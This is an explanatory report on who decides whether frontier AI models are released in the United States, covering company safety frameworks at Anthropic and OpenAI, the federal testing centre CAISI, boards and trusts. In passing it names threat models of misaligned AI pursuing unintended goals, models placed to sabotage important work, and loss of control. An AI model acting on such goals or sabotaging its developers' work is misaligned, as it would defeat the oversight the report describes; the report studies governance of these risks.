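# Who decides whether a frontier AI model is released: companies, federal agencies and industry-funded bodies

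## Release decisions and the powers held over them

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. A handful of companies, called frontier developers, build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The models write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The same abilities could help a criminal break into a hospital's network or a small group make a biological weapon, so somebody has to judge before each release whether the model is safe enough.

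In the United States, the company that develops a frontier AI model has mostly decided whether to release it. A federal agency now tests some models before release, a few states have passed laws, and there are plans for private bodies that the industry would pay for. It is hard to establish whether any of these can stop a release, because "deciding" covers several different powers, and the document that grants a power may be a poor guide to who prevails in a dispute.

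### From training to release

Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a neural network and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the network performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so theft is a danger well before release. During training, a developer can already make a safety decision by testing unfinished versions and stopping the run if one shows an ability that the company cannot yet contain. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation group METR compared the published policies of twelve companies and found that eight included conditions for halting development.

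Next, the company's own staff often start using the model, for instance to write code or research its successor. This is called internal deployment, to distinguish it from external deployment to customers or the public.

Testers measure dangerous capabilities, usually those that could help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. A fair test has to bring out the most that the model can do, so testers use a version that rarely refuses, connect it to tools and write expert prompts. Even then, the model may be capable of more than the test shows. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound because someone may later find a better way to use the same model.

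If the tests find something dangerous, the developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering out those requests, checking accounts, and tightening security around the weights. Testers then try to break the safeguards. Some companies write up the outcome as a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The next step is deciding whether to release the model. In established risk management, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, risk analysis estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, and risk evaluation compares that estimate with criteria for acceptable risk. The criteria are meant to be set during planning, before anyone has seen results. A developer that leaves them vague can decide what counts as acceptable after seeing how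 the model performed. Ziosi and colleagues find that the safety practices now emerging for frontier AI often fit badly with the established standards and may even undermine them.

Developers sometimes release a model to a small group of trusted users first and widen access later. Anthropic gave its Mythos model a restricted release of this kind in April 2026, as the Washington think tank CSIS notes in *Toward a Federal Framework*. After release, the developer monitors for misuse, fixes weaknesses that users find in the safeguards, and tests again before major updates. It can also withdraw the model if it runs on servers the company controls. Once the developer has published the weights, the release decision is final because the developer cannot recall other people's copies.

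Many of the rules on releasing models take effect at external release, so they can fail to cover internal deployment. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind promised a review before external deployments only for abilities that outsiders might misuse, but extended the promise to "large scale internal deployments" for abilities that could speed up AI research. The European Union's Code of Practice makes both the use and the sale of a model conditional on acceptable risk, but the fixed deadline for a full assessment is the day the model goes on the market. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, goes further than most by requiring large developers to describe how they review the risks when they decide to release a model "or use it extensively internally".

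The practice of regulating at the point of release probably comes from product safety, where the harm starts with a sale. It suits AI less well because a model that only employees use can be stolen, do damage inside the company's own systems, or help build a stronger successor, all before any outsider has a right to examine it.

### Eight powers

To say that a company or a government "decides" on a release runs together at least eight things it might be able to do.

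- Setting the standard: xAI did this when it chose, as its test for release, that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry.
- Obtaining information: federal testers have this power when a company lends them a model before launch.
- Advising: OpenAI's internal safety group recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision.
- Approving: under Google DeepMind's framework, a model with dangerous abilities stays in the building until a governance body has accepted its safety case.
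- Vetoing: a board committee would use a veto if it blocked a launch that the chief executive wanted.
- Recalling: Anthropic promised, in version 2.2 of its policy, to withdraw a released model if it could not bring the risk down in any other way.
- Reviewing afterwards: a state official does this on opening the incident report that New York's law requires within 72 hours.
- Punishing: a court might fine a company that broke the safety rules it was bound by.

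When a release needs someone's approval, the model is held back if that person is slow or absent. Someone who has only a veto must learn of the launch and act in time, or the model will be released.

Legislators have shown little interest in compulsory recall. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. CSIS found no such requirement in any of the newer bills it examined from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.

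### Accountability, and power on paper

A body can hold power over a release without having to answer for how it uses that power. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines accountability narrowly enough to test for it. He was writing about the European Union, where officials and critics used the word for almost anything good. He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a superior or a journalist.

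Each part of the definition excludes some practices. A developer that publishes its test results is transparent, but that alone does not make it accountable, since perhaps nobody in particular will examine the results. Consulting experts before a launch does not qualify either, because Bovens treats accountability as looking back on conduct, whereas consultation informs a decision before it is made. A committee that hears explanations but can do nothing about them also does not meet the definition.

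Bovens counts informal consequences, such as lost reputation and pressure to resign, alongside fines and vetoes that let a forum block or amend the actor's decision. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an ombudsman may expose a failure and parliament may then put pressure on the minister. The obligation can also be self-imposed, as in a voluntary audit, and many of AI companies' obligations are. A chief executive who must explain a launch to a board that can dismiss them is accountable on this definition, even if no law required the arrangement. This leaves open whether the executive could dissolve the board or replace its members.

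Formal authority over a release comes from a document such as a charter, contract or statute, while real power is the ability to get one's way when the parties disagree. The same party often has both. But a party with a written veto can lack real power if it depends on the other side for information, money or appointment, and someone with no written role in releases can still have a way to influence the decision.

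In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order under which companies may voluntarily give the government early access to their models. The order gave the government no formal say over a launch. But on June 12 the government used a separate power, issuing an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS.

Disputes like that are the best evidence of real power, but they are rare. If a safety committee has never opposed the company's chief executive, or has done so only in private, outsiders have little more than its charter from which to judge its power.

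### Three kinds of arrangement

Under a company framework, the developer writes its own safety rules, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether to release the model. Outsiders may advise or receive reports. Control therefore stays with the people who know the most about the model and those who have the most to gain from launching it.

A government agency is outside the company and can draw on public authority and on classified knowledge of threats that no company has. Its powers depend on the law, so some agencies license products before sale, while others can only ask to see them.

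An industry-funded body, often called a self-regulatory organization, writes and enforces rules for the companies that pay for it, sometimes under a government agency's supervision. American brokerage firms work under one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. Such a body can afford specialists that an agency cannot, but its members may want a say in how strict it becomes. Similar bodies have been proposed for frontier AI.

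The same questions apply to companies, federal agencies and industry-funded bodies: who sets the standard, who sees the evidence, who can approve, delay, stop or reverse a release, and who answers to whom for the result.

### What a safety framework contains

METR introduced the idea of company safety frameworks in 2023, and the first appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one. The documents differ a good deal, but most are based on a chain of conditional promises.

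The company starts with threat models, which are plausible ways an AI system could lead to a catastrophe. From these it derives capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for a response. A typical threshold is the ability to give significant help to people with only basic technical training who want to make and use a biological weapon. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared had thresholds of this kind. The framework also sets out when to test for these abilities, usually before release and in many cases also during training and after release.

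All twelve policies committed the company to limiting what users could do with a model that reached a threshold, and eleven also committed it to protecting the model's weights from theft. Nine set conditions for halting a deployment if the safeguards were not good enough. All twelve included accountability measures, such as oversight by a board or an outside party, and a procedure for revising the policy.

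The weak point is that the company decides when its own safeguards satisfy the halting conditions, which depend on phrases such as "sufficiently minimize" or "acceptable level". A framework that nobody could amend would soon be useless, because knowledge of AI risk changes fast, but the revision procedure lets the company rewrite its own promise.

Legislators have built on these documents more than replaced them. CSIS compared nine state, international and industry texts and found four duties in all of them: to have a framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, but the developer still chooses the thresholds in that framework.

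### CAISI, the federal testing center

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the US government. It is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced on November 1, 2023, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). Leading companies agreed to share details of their models with it voluntarily.

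Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a shift towards the potential of commercial AI, with safety evaluations continuing. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and promised that these would no longer limit innovators. By October 2026 the institute's official name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

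The center's duties barely changed with its second renaming. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers, help with voluntary standards, and unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It does not list the power to refuse a release. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the new agreements cover testing before deployment and assessment after it. CAISI therefore has two of the eight powers, access to information with the company's consent and the chance to advise.

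The center's position is insecure. Lutnick remade it by announcement in 2025. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill to put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The center hired a director in April 2026 but lost that director within days. The successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

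CAISI's organization chart may also no longer show who runs the center. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited to co-manage the center about six months earlier. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources. Critics fear that politics could alter or mute the center's findings, while others expect the arrangement to bring it more attention and perhaps more money.

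In August, members of Congress began asking why the center no longer published its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. The center does still publish other work. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on the center's draft guidance for measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI system's help. But the guidance explains how to run a test and doesn't provide the results that someone would need to question a particular release.

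## Anthropic: the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, gives the final decision on a release to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a member of staff called the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board of directors usually learns of their decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects most of the directors.

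### Who decides under the current policy

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering its released models and any internal model that it thinks could pose significantly greater risks. In-house specialists assess the models and write a draft. Other staff criticize the draft, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The August 2026 *Risk Report* includes a review by Claude of the chapter on misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

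The draft and the comments then go to Amodei and the officer. They decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the company's plans for training and release can go ahead. The report has to explain whether the models' benefits justify the risks, so there is no fixed level of danger at which they must say no.

| Matter | Who decides | The board | The Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Report, and the training and release plans that depend on it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Learns afterwards | Learns afterwards |
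| The same, if the case relies heavily on the risks that rivals pose anyway | Chief executive and officer, with both bodies | Must approve | Must approve |
| Changes to the policy | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and officer | Must approve | Gives its view |
| Choice of outside reviewers for a Risk Report | Anthropic's management | Gives its view | Must approve |

The officer's written duties include approving decisions on training and release, reviewing major contracts, making sure the safety work has enough resources, and deciding how the policy is interpreted. The policy does not name the officer. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer.

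The officer seems to hold a veto, since the officer and the chief executive decide together, but the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them and does not protect the officer from dismissal. If Amodei went ahead over the officer's objection, the officer could file a report of noncompliance, as any employee can. The company must investigate such reports and update the board on them every quarter. If a report proves true and involves a material safety risk, the board must be told promptly.

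The board and the Trust get a vote in one situation. Both must explicitly approve the Risk Report if Anthropic concedes that AI systems like its own are very risky, but the decision to go ahead rests in major part on the argument that its models add little to the danger because rivals' models are already available. On paper this is a veto, and it covers the excuse that a company in a race is most likely to use. Its weakness is that someone has to judge whether the argument played a "major role", and interpreting the policy is the officer's job.

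The board and the Trust also have less influence because Anthropic can release a new model before the next Risk Report. If the model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already publicly assessed, the company must publish an analysis of its risks, but the policy does not require anyone to show that analysis to the board or the Trust before launch. The Trust gets regular briefings on training and test results, where it can object, but the policy gives it no right to block a release at that point.

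Employees are a further check. At least 200 of them must receive the Risk Report without redactions. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received the full text, but the company restricted access because some information had become too sensitive to share with them all. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, though not whether its decisions were sound.

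Outside experts can publicly disagree with the company. The policy requires their review only when a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out what a reader would need to judge the risk. A model passes that threshold if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. The Trust can also demand a review at any time.

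The evaluation group METR examined the August report's chapter on automated research with access to a private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but says they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the group had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Reviewers like METR can embarrass Anthropic, but the company does not need their agreement to proceed.

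### How the Trust works

A company's board hires the chief executive and can dismiss them, so whoever elects the board has indirect power over the chief executive's decisions. Stockholders elect the board at most companies, but at Anthropic they share that power with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an independent body of five members with no financial interest in the company. Its trustees have included Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. When Cuéllar was appointed, Anthropic said that the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, so stockholders have no part in the choice.

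The trustees hold a special class of shares, called Class T, whose only important feature is the right to elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones. Anthropic later listed six directors: Amodei; his sister Daniela, the company's president; the investor Yasmin Razavi; the software executive Jay Kreps; Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; and Chris Liddell, a former Microsoft finance chief who worked in the first Trump White House. According to Anthropic, directors appointed by the Trust became the majority when the drug company executive Vas Narasimhan joined the board.

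Choosing that majority is the Trust's strongest power, but the trustees could use it against a release only indirectly, because they cannot dismiss Amodei. They would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them, and the directors would then have to overrule or remove him. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must themselves balance the stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, and they may strike that balance differently from the trustees who appointed them. This process would take weeks at least, and the policy lets the company tell the Trust about a decision after making it.

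Investors could also take away the Trust's powers. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust's terms without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the Trust gains board seats, so investors would now need very broad agreement.

Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November 2026, which may slowly change who could assemble such a majority. Founders, employees and early backers knew about the Trust when they joined or invested, and they can now sell to funds that care much less about it. The listing also makes it easier to sue the directors over how they balance profit and purpose. Delaware law requires stockholders in an unlisted public benefit corporation to hold 2% of the shares to bring such a suit, but in a listed one, shares worth $2 million are enough. A stockholder could argue that the directors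 had been too cautious or not cautious enough.

Going public has already led Anthropic to disclose one safety judgement. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic amended its prospectus on November 10 to say it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on "what we expect from future models". The day before, the company had published a technical report in which it placed its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the report covers a single model and the prospectus covers where the company's research is heading. A company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, which is probably a stronger reason for candour than anything in a voluntary policy.

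The Trust says little in public. It wrote the closing commentary for Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, an annual account of progress towards the company's mission. But the Responsible Scaling Policy does not require it to tell the public what it advised on a release or whether the company followed that advice.

### Version 3 and the promise to stop

For its first two and a half years, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a promise to stop if the company's safeguards were inadequate. The 2023 version required Anthropic to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The 2024 rewrite kept the company's "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 2.2, in force from May 2025, also required the company to act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels if a model needed stronger safeguards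 than it could put in place at once. None of these promises depended on what other developers did.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that all developers make a strong argument that not even the best-funded governments could steal the model or use it to cause a catastrophe. At that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical development work and analyse them with AI, test its safeguards and its models' behaviour, and publish what it finds. It hopes to meet the higher standard but "cannot commit" to doing so alone.

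Anthropic still has a firm duty to delay in two situations, both involving a model past the automated-research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, and Anthropic must delay until its own are at least as good. The policy warns that the company will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. If a careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic has no duty to delay. The policy also drops version 2.2's promise to withdraw a released model as a last resort.

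Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the paused company could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. The old thresholds were also becoming hard to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the AI research threshold, but admitted that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) emphasised new measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

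Critics object that a promise to stop matters most when competitors refuse to stop, which is when the new policy lets Anthropic continue. They also doubt that a company can fairly weigh the benefits of its own product against risks that fall on everyone else. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, makes this second point in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), as part of a wider argument for letting the government block releases. Lifland thinks government judgement, whatever its problems, is better than trusting companies "to accurately weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities".

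Like the halting conditions in other companies' frameworks, the old promise was less firm than it sounds, and Anthropic eventually rewrote it. But if the company had broken that promise, outsiders could have pointed to the breach. Now it can release a model that it considers dangerous without breaking a promise, provided that it explains why and, if it relies on the comparison with rivals, gets the approval of the board and the Trust.

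In April 2026 Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of its policy that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, even when the policy did not require a pause. It has used that freedom at least twice.

### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

That same month, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company first gave it to selected organizations that could use it to find and fix flaws before attackers exploited them. Anthropic could still use the model itself.

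No rule in the policy required the restriction, because none of its four thresholds covers cyberattacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems placed where they could sabotage important work, and one concerns automated research. Anthropic announced the restriction as a company decision and did not name the people who made it. The policy gives Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer authority over release plans, so they probably made the decision.

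Amodei could have reversed the decision, and the board could have done so by instructing him to release the model and replacing him if he refused. The Trust could have acted only through the directors it had appointed. Neither body had a formal vote, because the policy calls for their approval only when the company wants to go ahead. Anthropic has not disclosed whether the directors or trustees discussed the restriction beforehand or whether any objected. The only public intervention from outside came in June, when federal export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 further narrowed access to Anthropic's models.

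### The pause of November 30

Amodei announced a broader set of restraints on November 30. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for AI legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. In what it calls an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more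 capable.

The essay is vague about who decided on the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant passage, which begins "We recently decided". The passage does not mention the officer, the board or the Trust, and it cites no clause of the policy. Amodei said that no security or safety incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard.

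The policy's duty to delay probably did not apply, even though Anthropic had disclosed twenty days earlier that it had met the threshold for automated research. The duty applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, and Amodei described the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic will seldom be far enough ahead for the duty to apply.

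When Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2, the current version was still 3.4, from July. The new restraints are therefore not part of the policy, and Amodei could lift them without the board's approval and without consulting the Trust. He hopes to "formalize" them over time. Until then, the board could end or extend them only through its general authority over the chief executive, and the Trust could do so only through the board.

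The directors of the newly listed company presumably heard in advance that its next product would be late. But Anthropic has not said whether they voted on the delay, or whether the Trust asked for it, supported it or was simply told. Amodei, the chief executive, favored caution in both April and November. There is no public case of the officer, the board or the Trust refusing to release a model when he wanted to, so their power to stop him remains untested.

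It is also unclear how much the restraints achieve. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although he suspects that this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic continues its research during the delay. If the company kept up the 14-day wait for the whole period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) puts the delay to superintelligence at 37 days, but this figure comes from the same model, so it is not independent support.

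Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and he may be right about how far it would set Anthropic back. But a company can give up much of its lead and barely change when dangerous AI arrives. The forecasts also leave out the main purpose of the training delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even though it postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

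Investors did not seem worried. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. The shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before.

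## OpenAI: safety advisers, company leadership and the nonprofit's committee

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff advises on whether a model is safe to release. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides, and a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can stop the release. Anthropic's Trust can stop a release only when the company's case for it relies heavily on the risks that rivals pose anyway. But almost everyone on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, including Altman, also sits on the company's board. An earlier board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman, but he returned within five days.

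### How a release moves through the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI first published its safety framework in December 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version that governed its releases in the summer of 2026, dates from April 2025. It covers only severe harm, by which OpenAI means an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

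Each kind has two capability thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by helping novices make known biological weapons. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases such a model. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place even during development.

Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests and send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold. It can also ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. The test scores alone do not determine the finding, because the group also judges how far to trust the tests.

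When a model passes a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the model could contribute to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or recommend stronger safeguards or a narrower launch. It may consider what other companies' models already make possible. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but it must first judge that this adds no meaningful risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

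The group's recommendation goes to Altman or Altman's delegate, who can approve or reject it and formally accepts any remaining risk. They can also decide without hearing from the group, which under the framework "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". They choose its members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who settles disagreements. A member who repeatedly recommended against launches might not be reappointed.

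The group does make the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. This matters because a model outside the framework needs neither report.

Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, although OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive details. For major launches, the company promises to publish its reasons for going ahead. The framework does not require it to publish the group's recommendation, so if Altman overruled his advisers, outsiders might never learn of it.

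The board can reverse these decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand information. The framework describes this oversight in two sentences. An agreement that OpenAI signed six months later gives the committee stronger powers.

### What the Frontier Governance Framework added

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. It serves as the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and as the public summary of the one that the European Union's Code of Practice calls for. It covers more kinds of risk and smaller disasters than the older framework does, but it requires less in some important areas.

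| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own rules, which can go beyond the law | Compliance with Californian and EU rules |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
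| Response to the highest level of cyber capability | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Reduce the risk to an acceptable level before deployment |
| Outside experts | OpenAI will work with them if it thinks a launch warrants it and good testing is available | OpenAI may consult them |

The new framework also adds procedures, including a plan for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. For its most capable models in the EU, OpenAI must consider every six months whether to update its risk report. The framework makes one subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for obeying the Californian law and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible in Europe. The Safety and Security Committee and the Irish company's board see any important changes.

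Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, calls the new Frontier Governance Framework a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. It points out that OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 for breaking the new framework, and it doubts the company's commitment to promises that appear only in the old one. The doubt is reasonable, though the law probably encourages this split, because a company that can be fined for breaking its published framework has a reason to put its more ambitious promises somewhere else.

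OpenAI's rules on who decides whether a model is released are mostly in its older, voluntary framework. OpenAI refers readers of the new framework to an appendix of the old one for details of how it governs deployment. It is unclear whether that single reference would let California enforce the appendix.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2023 its board controlled a for-profit company in which Microsoft had invested billions of dollars, and the directors could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting any investor. They did so on November 17, 2023, and their only public explanation was that he had not been consistently candid with them.

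More came out in the spring of 2026, when a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk went to trial. Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the charitable mission to enrich insiders. According to California Insider, the directors who removed Altman had cited a "consistent pattern of lying" and concerns about safety procedures. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Mira Murati, the technology chief who briefly replaced Altman, testified that he told different people opposite things. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, and a director who had voted for the dismissal both suggested in testimony that the company was failing its mission, according to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site. The jury nevertheless sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live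 updates* (2026).

Nobody in 2023 disputed that OpenAI's board could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, but the company depended on employees who could leave. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had offered to create an AI project for Altman, Brockman and any employees who left with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although as a director he had voted for the dismissal. Investors also pressed for Altman's return, and many employees stood to lose money on a planned share sale if the company collapsed.

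Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Microsoft, which had no seat or vote on that board, wanted him back, as did the staff and the other investors. They prevailed because the directors could not keep the company running without them.

An independent inquiry into the allegations against Altman produced no written report, according to Tech Brew's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation. Tech Brew also says the board has since been "filled with Altman's allies".

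### The Foundation and the attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which is also Anthropic's legal form. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and was to own about a quarter of the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), which names Microsoft among the outside investors.

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, regardless of the size of its stake. These shares give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. Anthropic's Trust has a similar right, but only over some of the board's seats. But Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, whereas the Foundation has a stake in OpenAI that Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion. That money is for charity, but the Foundation will have less of it if OpenAI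 loses its lead by being cautious.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have contested the restructuring because they supervise charities in their states. They agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the company's first proposal.

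The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. This is the broadest of the company's concessions. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people in every area, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's directors must balance profit against purpose, so OpenAI's rule is stricter on paper. But it may be hard to enforce, because a director can usually argue that releasing a model serves humanity.

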